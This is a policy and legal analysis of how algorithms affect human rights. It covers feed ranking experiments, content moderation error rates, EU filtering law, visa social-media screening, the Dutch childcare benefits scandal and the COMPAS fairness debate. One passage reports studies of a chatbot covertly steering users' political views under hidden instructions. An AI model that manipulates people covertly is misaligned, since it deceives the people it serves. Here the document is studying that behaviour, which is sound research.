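A social media feed influences people by changing which posts they see. (Whether a platform may promote or hide posts is mainly a question of freedom of expression.) Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram found that switching from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one had no detectable effect on political attitudes. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a possible explanation, based on an experiment in the summer of 2023 that randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks.

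Users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm moved towards conservative views on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, 25% of them thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The algorithm promoted conservative posts and led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was turned off. A right to turn off personalised ranking may therefore not undo its effects on people who have already used it. The algorithm did not detectably change which party people supported or how much they disliked the other side.

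Changing how feeds rank posts can affect that dislike. In a ten-day experiment with 1,256 X users, reported in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), people felt warmer towards the other party when they saw fewer hostile partisan posts and colder when they saw more. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), Stray, Baker and colleagues used a browser extension to test five alternative rankings with 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X over six months around the 2024 US election. Some rankings favoured posts that bridge political divides, and one added news. Together they reduced partisan hostility by only about 0.03 standard deviations, though the extension worked only on desktop computers.

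| Influence | What people knew | Effect in standard deviations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One open argument with a chatbot | They could see that it was arguing | 0.36 on basic income |
| Eight weeks of covert argument | Nobody told them about the instructions, though some sensed bias | 0.034 on basic income |
| Seven weeks of X's algorithm | They knew it was on, but not what it promoted | 0.12 on policy and current events |
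| Six months of alternative rankings | They had agreed to take part, but did not know which ranking they had | 0.03 less hostility to the other party |

The outcomes differ, so the sizes are only roughly comparable.

### Whether an absolute right can have a vague edge

These results make the line between persuasion and manipulation harder to draw. The open argument passes Shaheed's test of concealment, but it had by far the largest effect. Hackenburg's participants were also bad at spotting false claims in conversations of this kind. The covert assistant fails the test but had almost no effect. Courts that looked for hidden influence would therefore miss the most effective kind, but if they looked for large effects instead, they might condemn a good argument. The drafters of the Covenant did not want its ban on coercion to cover "moral or intellectual persuasion".

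A right can be absolute even if its limits are vague. The Convention's ban on torture and on inhuman or degrading treatment is absolute, though nobody can say exactly where degrading treatment begins. The Strasbourg Court asks whether the treatment reached a minimum level of severity, considering how long it lasted, its effects, and sometimes the victim's age and health. Judges could ask similar questions about manipulation. An absolute right is supposed to stop them from weighing it against other interests, but this approach would bring that weighing back into the definition of manipulation. A court reluctant to condemn a popular practice could simply decide that it is not manipulation.

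The British human rights lawyer Susie Alegre has made the best-known case for reviving the right to freedom of thought, in a 2017 article and in her book *Freedom to Think* (2022). She argues that privacy law has not stopped companies and governments from trying to learn and influence what people think. Because privacy is a qualified right, they can defend profiling by pointing to security, commercial interests or a ticked consent box. An absolute right would rule out some practices entirely, and she wants a ban on advertising that depends on surveillance.

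Sceptics answer that existing law covers most of this. EU law gives special protection to data about political opinions and religious beliefs, including some inferred data. In 2019 Spain's Constitutional Court overturned a law that let parties collect people's political opinions online for campaigns. Shaheed cites the case because the court saw a threat to "ideological freedom", but the court struck the law down mainly because it lacked data protection safeguards.

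Broadening the right also creates problems. Some scholars, including Alegre, have suggested that a diary or a search history can be part of a person's thinking. If it were, its protection would be absolute, and police could never search a suspect's phone. Shaheed acknowledged that this would complicate the work of the justice system, and noted that privacy law already protects such records.

The sceptics' argument is stronger for inference, which nearly always involves personal data, than for steering, because a chatbot can overwhelm someone with claims without using any information about them. The limits of the right to freedom of thought are vaguest for steering, so narrower rules, such as the EU AI Act's ban on certain manipulative systems, seem more workable there. The right is probably most useful against penalties for predicted views, because judges would not need to decide what counts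 as manipulation.

Any rule about steering can work only if someone can detect the steering. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in a chatbot's replies, so outsiders could regularly ask it the same questions and look for a political shift. Feeds are harder to check because each user sees a different one. Gauthier's team could run their experiment without X's cooperation only because X let users choose between the two feeds.

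## Freedom of expression and assembly: automated removal, ranking and monitoring

Platforms delete some posts and rank others so low that hardly anyone sees them. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the right to receive information as well as to impart it, so a wrongful removal harms readers as well as the author. Article 11 protects peaceful assembly, which people now often organise online, and in 2020 the UN Human Rights Committee took the view that the equivalent right in the Covenant also covers online gatherings. Both rights are qualified, so a state may limit them under the same three-part test that applies to privacy.

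### From upload to removal

Large platforms usually check a new post in stages. Software first compares the file with a list of files that people have already judged unlawful. It reduces each image or video to a short code, called a hash, which stays nearly the same if someone shrinks or recompresses the file. This matching works well for images of child sexual abuse, which are unlawful almost wherever they appear. It works less well for a terrorist group's video, because a journalist's copy has the same hash as a supporter's.

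Other posts go to classifiers, models trained on posts that human reviewers have labelled. A classifier estimates the probability that a post breaks a particular rule. If the probability is above a high threshold, the software deletes the post. If it is between that threshold and a lower one, the platform may send the post to a reviewer or show it to fewer people, which is known as demotion.

Suppose a classifier checks a million posts for unlawful threats, and 5,000 of them really are unlawful.

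| Threshold for removal | Unlawful posts removed | Unlawful posts missed | Lawful posts removed | Share of removals that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.60 | 4,500 | 500 | 4,975 | 47% |
| 0.80 | 3,500 | 1,500 | 995 | 78% |
| 0.95 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 100 | 95% |

As with reoffending scores, moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The platform could instead delete posts scoring above 0.95 and have people check the 7,375 posts between 0.60 and 0.95, which would take about 123 hours at a minute each.

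Demotion is milder than deletion but harder to notice. In October 2023 X restricted the account of Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher, after he posted about an EU plan to scan messages for images of child abuse. The software had apparently misclassified a post about the plan as connected with the abuse itself. In July 2024 an Amsterdam court ruled that X had been required to give him a proper explanation.

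### Why classifiers misread posts

The sentence "I will kill you" may be a threat, a joke between friends or a victim's account of a threat. Telling which it is often requires information from outside the post about who wrote it and for whom. Satire is especially hard to classify because satirists mock a view by repeating it in exaggerated form, so a parody of a racist may contain more racist phrases than a racist's own post.

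Rules with exceptions cause similar mistakes. Facebook removed a Czech photographer's nude picture even though the photographer had blurred both nipples, as its rules require, according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026). The centre is an independent body that reviews platforms' decisions for users in the EU. It has also dealt with a post showing someone checking themselves for cancer, which a platform had removed as nudity.

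A classifier also learns the mistakes of the reviewers who label its training data. If reviewers who don't know a dialect label its idioms as threats, the model will go on to do the same in far more posts than the reviewers saw. The problem is worst in languages with little training data, because a few hundred wrong labels are a much larger share of 5,000 examples than of five million.

Sometimes the problem is the moderation rule itself. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, long treated the Arabic word often translated as "martyr" as praise whenever someone used it about a person on its list of dangerous individuals. People also use the word in news reports and to describe victims of violence. In 2024 the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions, found that the word had led to more removals than any other word or phrase on Meta's platforms. Meta later narrowed the rule.

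Large language models handle context better than older classifiers and need fewer labelled examples. In one test they beat both Meta's automated systems and its human reviewers at spotting scammers who impersonate celebrities, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). Meta plans to replace some human review with such models. Detecting impersonation is a different task from recognising satire in a regional dialect, so the test is weak evidence of how well the models would handle the hardest cases.

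### What the error figures show

According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company was removing millions of items a day in December 2024 and estimated that one or two in every ten of these removals may have been mistakes. The estimate excluded its campaigns against large-scale spam. By the time the report was published, Meta had announced that it would focus its automated searches on illegal and severe content and rely more on users' reports for the rest.

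Meta has since published its "precision", the share of removals that were correct. On Facebook it was above 90% in the third quarter of 2025 and about 91% at the end of June 2026, and on Instagram it rose from 87% to about 92%, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Meta also said that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content posted in that 2025 quarter. People posted hundreds of billions of items in that time, and 0.1% of 200 billion would be 200 million wrongful removals.

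Precision does not measure how many harmful posts a platform misses. In the table above, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.95 lifts precision from 78% to 95% but doubles the number of unlawful posts left up. Meta removed 3.4 million posts for hateful conduct in the first quarter of 2025, down from 7.4 million a year earlier, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* (2025).

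Meta reports that the prevalence of most kinds of harmful content stayed about the same, which suggests that missing more violations did little damage. But Meta changed its rules in January 2025, so the later figures count different things as violations. The digital rights group SMEX (2025) argues that the figures probably do not reflect what is on the platforms. Meta also judges whether a removal was correct by its own rules, which forbid a good deal of lawful speech.

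The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to record their moderation decisions in a public database. Chiara Drolsbach and Nicolas Pröllochs analysed 156 million entries from two months of 2023 and found that software had detected and decided most cases, although X reported using no automation. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users have appealed against 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems since the act took effect, and the platforms reversed 30% of them.

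That 30% is not an error rate, because two biases probably affect it. As with Michigan's benefit appeals, strong cases are probably overrepresented, which raises the figure, but platforms judge their own mistakes, which probably lowers it. Appeals Centre Europe, an outside body, examined the disputed content in about 2,900 cases between April 2025 and March 2026 and disagreed with the platform in 59% of them.

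| What the user disputed | Cases reviewed | Platform's decision overturned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Removal of the user's own post | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Refusal to remove a post | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| Suspension of an account | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

Platforms make mistakes both in removing posts and in leaving them up, sometimes under the same rule. Of the hate speech decisions it reviewed, the centre overturned 45% of removals and 70% of decisions to leave reported posts up.

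More than 5,000 suspension disputes qualified for review, but the bottom row is small because platforms mostly failed to send the content that had led to the ban. When that happens, the centre decides for the user by default, as it did in 72% of all its decisions. These decisions do not bind the platforms, so the account may stay closed.

### Meta's moderation in May 2021

In May 2021, protests over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem led to fighting between Israel and Hamas. Palestinians complained that Facebook and Instagram were deleting their posts. Meta commissioned a review from BSR, a responsible-business consultancy, which published its findings in September 2022.

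BSR concluded that Meta's actions appeared to have harmed Palestinian users' freedom of expression and assembly, political participation and right to equal treatment. Meta wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user. It had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, so its software searched Arabic posts much more actively and more Hebrew posts that broke the rules stayed up. BSR suspected that the Arabic classifiers made more errors with Palestinian Arabic, and that Meta had sent some posts to reviewers who did not know the dialect. On peak days, reviewers faced up to ten times the usual number of cases.

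The errors also had lasting effects. Each removal added a strike to the user's account, and strikes made the account's posts less visible. Meta cancelled the strikes of users who won an appeal, but those who never appealed kept theirs. Meta also did not tell users when it reduced the visibility of their posts.

Instagram hid #AlAqsa from search results, which affected anyone following the protests at the Al-Aqsa Mosque in Jerusalem, one of Islam's holiest sites. An employee of a Meta contractor had mistakenly added the term to the blocked hashtags, using a US Treasury list that included the Al-Aqsa Brigade, an armed group. Meta also limited the spread of any post that people had reshared repeatedly, whatever it was about. This can slow incitement, but it also slows news of where a protest is.

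BSR could not say what the right removal rates would have been, because nobody knows how many posts in each language broke the rules. It did not publish Meta's internal data. BSR also found wrongful removals of Israeli posts. Meta accepted ten of the 21 recommendations in full and four in part, refused one and promised to study the other six (Sissons, 2022, *An Independent Due Diligence Exercise into Meta’s Human Rights Impact*).

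### What EU law asks of filters and complaints

The EU's 2019 copyright directive makes platforms liable when users upload protected films or music without permission. To escape liability, a platform must show, among other things, that it made its best efforts to keep out works their owners had identified. Poland argued that this forced platforms to filter every upload and so breached freedom of expression.

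In *Republic of Poland v European Parliament and Council of the European Union* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union agreed that platforms could comply with the EU's 2019 copyright directive only by using automatic filters, and that this limited users' freedom of expression. It upheld the directive because of its safeguards. Users keep the right to quote, review and parody, and can complain and go to court if a platform blocks their content. Platforms also do not have to block content if they would need to assess independently whether it is unlawful. The court added that a filter that might not adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful content would be incompatible with freedom of expression.

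Read strictly, that last condition rules out most filters, since matching software can recognise a song but can't tell when it is being parodied. The rule about independent assessment makes the condition workable. A platform can let software block a complete film, but deciding whether a 20-second clip in a video review counts as quotation takes judgement, so the clip should stay up until the copyright owner objects.

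Communia, which campaigns for a wider public domain, points out that the court set no criteria for presuming an upload lawful, although its own adviser had proposed some. German law generally presumes that using up to 15 seconds of a film or song is lawful when a user combines it with other material. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, expects platforms to block too much anyway because of the legal risk. This is plausible, since a platform that lets a pirated film through may have to pay the studio, whereas blocking a parody costs it almost nothing.

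Quintais (2022) notes in *Between Filters and Fundamental Rights* that the ruling may matter beyond copyright. For other content, the DSA instead lets a platform delete a post by software alone but gives the user rights afterwards. The platform must give reasons and disclose whether it used automated tools. It must accept complaints for at least six months, and it may not decide them "solely on the basis of automated means". It must also publish indicators of how accurate its automated tools are and have due regard to users' fundamental rights when applying its own terms.

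The DSA therefore requires human review only when someone complains, and Britain has now adopted much the same rule for automated decisions in general. This seems reasonable for a single post, which the platform can restore within days. It is much less satisfactory for a suspended account that someone needs for work, or during a protest, when a post restored a week later is of little use.

### When the state answers for a removal

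In *Poland* the judges attributed the limit on expression to the EU legislature because the limit followed directly from the liability rule. A state therefore cannot escape its human rights duties by making a company do the filtering. Meta, for example, restricted more than 27 million items in the second half of 2025 to comply with local laws, some of them through automatic blocks in Indonesia, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

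Most removals have no such direct link to a law. In the first half of 2025, 99% of the decisions that platforms reported in the EU enforced their own terms. But companies often take governments into account when they write those terms. BSR thought Meta searched Arabic posts so actively partly because Meta's policies incorporate legal obligations about designated terrorist organisations. The Council of Europe classed systems that companies use to achieve a government's policy objectives as neither clearly public nor clearly private.

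Officials can also press a company informally. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) the US Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing speech on the government's behalf. Coercion is hard to prove, because a polite request from a regulator can work as well as a threat and leave less evidence.

If the company acts entirely by its own choice, the state has at most a positive obligation to protect the speaker. In *Appleby v. the United Kingdom* (2003), the owner of a shopping centre stopped campaigners from collecting signatures there. The Strasbourg Court found no violation because the campaigners could reach people in other ways, but it accepted that the state might have to step in where a private owner's ban prevents any effective exercise of the right. Someone banned from one platform can usually join another, so few users would meet this test unless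 the platform dominates public debate in their country.

In a 2018 report to the Human Rights Council, David Kaye, then the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression, urged the companies to base their rules on human rights law instead of their own commercial interests or each country's demands. A platform would then have to make its rules clear enough for users to follow, and restrict a post only where necessary and proportionate. Kaye also called for outside audits of automated tools and urged governments not to require companies to filter or monitor posts in advance. His recommendations are not binding, though BSR credited Meta with trying to apply the Covenant's test of necessity and proportionality in 2021.

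Critics reply that platforms have speech rights too. Sperry (2025), in *Meta's Announcement*, treats moderation as a company's editorial judgment, which governments should not direct. Mike Masnick, who runs the technology blog Techdirt, argues that only governments, or people acting on their behalf, can censor. The US Supreme Court largely accepted the speech-rights argument in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), where most of the justices regarded the ordering of a feed as the platform's own expression.

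This is a good argument against laws that dictate which lawful opinions a platform must carry. It is weaker against a duty to give reasons and hear complaints, because a platform under that duty can still choose its rules and only has to apply them correctly.

Companies also argue that nobody could moderate billions of posts by hand, which is true of the initial check but not of appeals. The 165 million appeals in the EU over two years come to about 226,000 a day. At a minute each, that is a day's work for about 470 people across all the platforms.

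### Screening that deters speech and protest

A state can also silence people by letting them know that it reads what they post. When it ruled for Nikolay Glukhin, the Moscow metro protester, the Strasbourg Court warned that using facial recognition against peaceful protesters could deter others from speaking or demonstrating.

In March 2025 the US State Department began an initiative called "Catch and Revoke" to cancel the visas of students it accused of "pro-Hamas" activity. Later that month it told consular officers to review the social media of all student visa applicants, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. Axios reported that officials were using AI to review the accounts of tens of thousands of students.

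Three labour unions, UAW, CWA and AFT, sued the US government in October 2025. Their *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that the government uses AI and other automated tools to search the posts of visa holders and permanent residents for views it dislikes, including hostility to American culture or institutions and remarks that officials see as making light of the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. The unions also allege that members have deleted accounts, avoided protests and stayed away from union elections, and that some citizens have stopped posting to protect relatives.

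No court has yet tested these allegations at trial. Deterrence is hard to prove, because nobody can count the posts people decided not to write. Jonathon Penney (2016) found indirect evidence of it in visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism, which fell abruptly after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by American intelligence in June 2013.

Monitoring software can deter people from speaking even when it is inaccurate. A student who knows that officers look for support for Hamas, but does not know how the software identifies it, may avoid posting about Gaza at all. If the software misreads quotations and irony, people have more reason to keep quiet, because careful wording no longer protects them.

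American courts have long been reluctant to hear such cases. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972) the Supreme Court held that people could not sue over army surveillance merely because its existence deterred them from speaking. In June 2025 a federal appeals court dismissed two documentary film organisations' challenge to the rule that visa applicants must disclose their social media accounts. The organisations had not shown that winning would remedy their injuries, the court held, according to Bloomberg Law's *DC Circuit Nixes Suit Over Social Media Review for Visa Seekers* (2025).

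The government made a similar argument against the unions, which point to concrete losses, such as members who withdrew and workers who did not join. On 1 October 2026 Judge Alvin Hellerstein allowed their case to proceed, according to EFF (2026), which represents them. The Strasbourg Court is more open to such claims. In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015) it accepted that a person may sometimes challenge a secret surveillance law without proving that anyone had watched them.

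Other courts have already ruled against the policy of deporting people for their views. A Boston judge found in September 2025 that the policy unconstitutionally deterred speech. The government has appealed, and its latest brief is dated 29 October 2026 (Knight First Amendment Institute, *Government's Response and Reply*, 2026). In August a Californian judge, Noël Wise, ruled for Stanford University's student newspaper, which had reported that some international students were afraid to speak (CBS News, *Trump cannot deport students for criticizing Israel, federal judge rules*).

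In July 2026 a court in Washington suspended a policy of refusing visas to people who had worked in content moderation or on disinformation, which the government describes as censorship. The order did not stop the review of visa applicants' social media, which has since spread to more types of visa, according to the immigration law firm Fragomen (2026).

The government's case rests partly on its wide power to decide which foreigners may stay. It has a legitimate reason to look for people who plan violence, and public posts may reveal them. The judges objected to punishing people for their opinions. European law is not entirely clear on this point, because Article 16 of the Convention lets states restrict the political activity of foreigners. In *Perinçek v. Switzerland* (2015), the Strasbourg Court confined the article to activities that directly affect the political process, which would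 rarely include a student's post about a war.

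## Equal treatment: protected groups, proxies and unequal error rates

Outside Article 16, states usually need an objective and reasonable justification for treating foreigners worse. Software can discriminate without its designers noticing, either directly, by using nationality, race or sex, or indirectly, as the invented city's program did with its postcode points.

### How a system comes to disadvantage a group

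The clearest example of unequal treatment is a program that takes a protected characteristic as an input. COMPAS, the risk score in *Loomis*, used the defendant's sex, and the Wisconsin court accepted this for the sake of accuracy.

Removing a protected characteristic from a system's data often changes little, because a proxy can provide the same information. In *CHEZ* (2015), which did not involve an automated system, the EU's Court of Justice considered whether a district had been used as a proxy for ethnic origin. To stop tampering, a Bulgarian electricity company had mounted its meters six or seven metres up in a mostly Roma district, but at about 1.7 metres elsewhere. The court held that this was direct discrimination if the company had chosen the district because of its residents' ethnic origin. Otherwise, the company would still have to show that no milder measure would have worked.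 Fraud models that add points to a person's risk score for living in certain postcodes raise the same questions.

Past decisions can also bias a model when designers use them as labels, the answers the model learns to predict. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied an American program that selected patients for extra care. Its designers had trained it to predict medical costs as a stand-in for illness. Hospitals spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the program rated Black patients as healthier than they were. Correcting this would have raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

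Unequal checking also skews the labels, as in the two-district example, where investigators found more cheats in one district simply because they checked more people there. The Council of Europe warned in 2020 that such feedback loops can reinforce existing biases.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state pays part of the cost of childcare, and about 583,000 households received this benefit in 2020. The tax authority pays in advance, after few checks, and reclaims the money later if the claim was wrong. From 2011 politicians pushed the authority to focus on fraud. The pressure grew after a criminal group brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses, claimed benefits in their names and sent them home.

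In 2013 the authority introduced a risk model, which the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (2020) describes. The model was trained on examples of correct and incorrect applications. It compared each new application with these examples on a few dozen indicators, such as the distance between home and nursery, and gave the application a score between 0 and 1. Each month staff received the 100 highest-scoring applications but could not see why they had scored so highly. They could withhold the payment and ask the parent for evidence.

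One indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch. The regulator confirmed its use from March 2016 to October 2018, though the tax authority said it dated from 2013. The authority removed it only because it no longer helped to predict errors. The model did not distinguish between foreign nationalities and counted people with dual nationality as Dutch, which many accounts of the scandal get wrong. The authority used dual nationality elsewhere, in searches for organised fraud, and kept dual nationality records that it should have deleted. In May 2018 it still had a second nationality on record for more than 1.4 million people, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020).

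Between 2004 and 2019 the authority also stopped parents' benefits and ordered them to repay everything they had received, sometimes over tiny mistakes, according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). A parent who had received €10,000 and could not prove a payment of €200 to the nursery might have to repay all of it. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, accepted this all-or-nothing reading of the law until 2019. Families lost their homes, marriages broke up, and social workers removed more than 1,600 children of affected parents. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2024 that the state had been "blind to people, blind to justice and blind to people's rights".

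The model probably caused only part of this. At 100 applications a month, it would have selected about 3,100 during the period when the regulator could confirm that the nationality indicator was in use, although the authority also said that it checked in principle every application scoring above 0.8. More than 50,000 parents were wrongly accused of fraud, according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit scandal compensation plan will go ahead* (2024). Many came under suspicion because investigators suspected their nursery or childminding agency and then treated all its customers as fraudsters. The model made foreigners more likely to be checked, and the harsh rules made the consequences of a check disastrous.

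The regulator found that the tax authority had unlawfully kept records of dual nationality and unlawfully used nationality to score applicants and search for organised fraud. The scoring and the searches were also discriminatory. Residence status affects entitlement to the benefit, but the model did not look at whether a foreigner lived in the country lawfully. It used a broader and more intrusive category than it needed. In its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), the regulator fined the finance minister €2.75 million. The minister accepted the findings and explained that the indicator came from what staff had found in earlier checks, which meant that past suspicion was built into the model's inputs.

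A second *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2022) imposed a €3.7 million fine for a fraud blacklist that the tax office had run from 2013 to 2020. The blacklist included 270,000 people, according to DutchNews.nl's *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist* (2022). An internal investigation found that managers had told staff to treat nationality and appearance as signs of fraud (WTOP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022)). The ministry paid both fines out of public money, so they mattered mainly as findings that the tax office had broken privacy law.

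The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021 and promised every affected parent €30,000, with more for those who could prove greater losses. It later added €2,000 to €10,000 for each child and expected about 95,000 children to qualify, according to NL Times' *Children hurt in tax office benefits scandal will get compensation* (2021). By 2024, estimates of the total cost had reached €14 billion.

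A flat sum is quick to pay but makes mistakes more likely. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 people had received €30,000 or more without being victims (NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026)). Senior officials had ignored internal warnings, and the extra cases delayed help for real victims. The ministry will not reclaim the money, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). A second wave of repayment demands would have been hard to defend after what had happened to these families.

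Claims for larger losses take longer to settle. One foundation that handles them settles about 300 a month and would need to settle 675 a month to meet the government's end-of-2027 target, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). On 2 December 2026 the Council of State said it could not set a realistic deadline for the benefits office to decide such claims (Raad van State, *Geen realistische beslistermijn vast te stellen bij besluiten Dienst Toeslagen*, 2026). It will continue to order decisions within two weeks, a deadline the office will presumably still miss.

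In September the government shelved, at least for now, a promised review of every case in which social workers had removed a child (EenVandaag, *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire*, 2026). On 25 November the Hague District Court held the state liable for harm suffered by one affected parent's children (Blik op nieuws, *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*). The ruling covers only one family, but other children could rely on its reasoning, and three members of parliament have already put questions about it to the government (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026).

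### Student grants and Swedish parents

DUO, the Dutch agency for student finance, discriminated in its fraud checks even though it never used nationality. Students who live away from their parents get a larger grant, and DUO looked for students who had falsely claimed to have moved out. From 2012 it gave students risk points for being young, being in vocational rather than academic education, and having an address close to their parents'. Inspectors then visited the students and sometimes questioned their neighbours.

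In 2023 Dutch journalists reported that nearly all of the several hundred accused students represented by lawyers came from migrant families. That was weak evidence by itself because it covered only students with lawyers. But a later analysis, using family background data that Statistics Netherlands holds and DUO lacks, confirmed that the profile selected students with a non-European background more often. These students more often take vocational courses and more often live near their parents. DUO had never tested whether its criteria were justified. The minister apologised in March 2024, and that November the government set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 students.

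Sweden's Social Insurance Agency scores parents who claim benefits for staying home with a sick child. Its investigators may search the social media accounts of high scorers, request data from schools and banks, and interview neighbours. In November 2024 the investigative group Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet reported that the scoring system wrongly flagged women, people with a foreign background, low earners and people without a degree more often than others. They also reported that it was poor at catching men and high earners who had claimed wrongly.

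The agency had refused to disclose how the program worked, but the journalists obtained data from the government inspectorate that supervises the agency. The data included parents whom the agency had picked at random. Without a random sample, nobody can tell how many wrongful claims a model misses, or in which groups. The inspectorate had concluded in 2018 that the program did not treat people equally, and the agency had rejected the analysis. The agency told the journalists that the program complied with the law and that flagged parents still received the benefit if they were entitled to it. That is a fair point about payment, but it does not address the intrusion of an investigation, in which an investigator may question a parent's neighbours.

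### Proving indirect discrimination with statistics

The leading European case on this kind of evidence came from the Czech city of Ostrava, where children who did badly in a psychological test went to special schools with a simpler curriculum. The rules did not mention ethnic origin. Eighteen Roma children complained. Their lawyers surveyed head teachers and found that 50.3% of Roma pupils attended special schools, compared with 1.8% of other pupils, so a Roma child was about 28 times as likely to attend one.

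In *D.H. and Others v. the Czech Republic* (2007), the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights found a violation by 13 votes to 4. Its reasoning has three steps, which a claimant could follow against a scoring program:

1. The claimant shows a difference in effect. Statistics are enough if they look "reliable and significant" on critical examination, and the claimant does not have to prove that anyone intended to discriminate.
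2. The burden then shifts to the government, which must show that the difference has objective causes unrelated to ethnic origin.
3. If the difference concerns race or ethnic origin, the judges interpret any justification as strictly as possible. They accept none for a difference based exclusively or decisively on ethnic origin.

The Czech government objected that the figures reflected head teachers' opinions and that no official data on pupils' ethnic origin existed. The judges accepted that the figures might not be entirely reliable, but the government had offered no others, and several independent bodies had described the same pattern.

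The government also argued that the tests measured ability. The judges answered that there was at least a danger that the tests were biased, because their designers had the majority population in mind, and that such tests could not justify the difference in treatment. The parents' consent did not justify it either, since they had signed pre-completed forms that did not explain the alternatives. The reasoning about the tests matters most for software, because a risk score is also a test that everyone takes. By that reasoning, a state cannot defend unequal results by pointing to a score whose bias it has never ruled out.

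One of the four dissenters, Judge Jungwiert, objected that the Court had judged a country's entire education system. The majority found that the system harmed Roma children as a group, so it did not examine the eighteen cases individually. That approach greatly helps people scored by a program, because few of them could show what their score would have been without the bias.

Secrecy prevents claimants from taking the first step. A parent whom the Dutch model selected in 2017 would have received a request for documents. To rely on *D.H.*, she would have needed to know how often the model selected foreigners and how often it selected Dutch citizens, which only the tax authority could work out. In July 2017 the authority told the regulator that it did not select applicants for checks by nationality, but in April 2019 the director of the benefits office admitted that this answer had been wrong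 or incomplete. An employee had deleted the searches by nationality, citing data protection rules, so even the regulator could not establish how often they had been run.

Courts have some answers to this. *D.H.* repeats an older principle that when the authorities alone know the facts, judges may expect a convincing explanation from them. In *Danfoss* (1989), the EU's Court of Justice held that when employees cannot understand a pay system and women show that they earn less on average, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate. In *Meister* (2012), it decided that a rejected job applicant has no right to see the employer's file on the person hired, but that if the employer refuses to disclose any information, judges may count that against it.

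All of this helps only someone who already suspects a program. The agency may also hold no data on ethnic origin, as in Ostrava, because data protection law restricts collecting it. The EU now permits some use of sensitive data to check systems for bias. In the student grant case, a statistics office linked the data instead, so the agency never saw them.

### ProPublica and the two meanings of a fair score

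Even when the data are available, people may disagree about whether they show discrimination, as they did over COMPAS. For *Machine Bias*, published in May 2016, Julia Angwin and colleagues at ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and checked which of them the police charged with a new crime within two years.

In 2016, ProPublica found that COMPAS, a program used to predict reoffending, had labelled 45% of Black defendants who did not reoffend as medium or high risk, compared with 23% of white defendants who did not reoffend. Among defendants who did reoffend, it had labelled 48% of white defendants and 28% of Black defendants as low risk.

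Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, answered that the scores meant the same thing for both groups. Among defendants with a medium or high score, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. A judge who saw such a score could draw roughly the same conclusion whatever the defendant's race.

Both sets of figures come from the same data:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
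| --- | --- | --- |
| People in the data | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Labelled medium or high risk | 59% | 35% |
| Of those labelled, share who reoffended | 63% | 59% |
| Of those who reoffended, share labelled | 72% | 52% |
| Of those who did not reoffend, share labelled | 45% | 23% |

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed why the two claims can both be true. Let $p$ be the base rate, $PPV$ the share of flags that are right (the positive predictive value) and $TPR$ the share of reoffenders whom the program flags (the true positive rate). In a group of $N$ people, $pN$ reoffend and the program correctly flags $TPR \times pN$ of them. For each correct flag there are $(1-PPV)/PPV$ wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the $(1-p)N$ people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

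$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-PPV}{PPV} \times TPR$$

Take two groups of 1,000 people, and let $PPV$ and $TPR$ both be 60% in each.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 120 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 80 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 10% |

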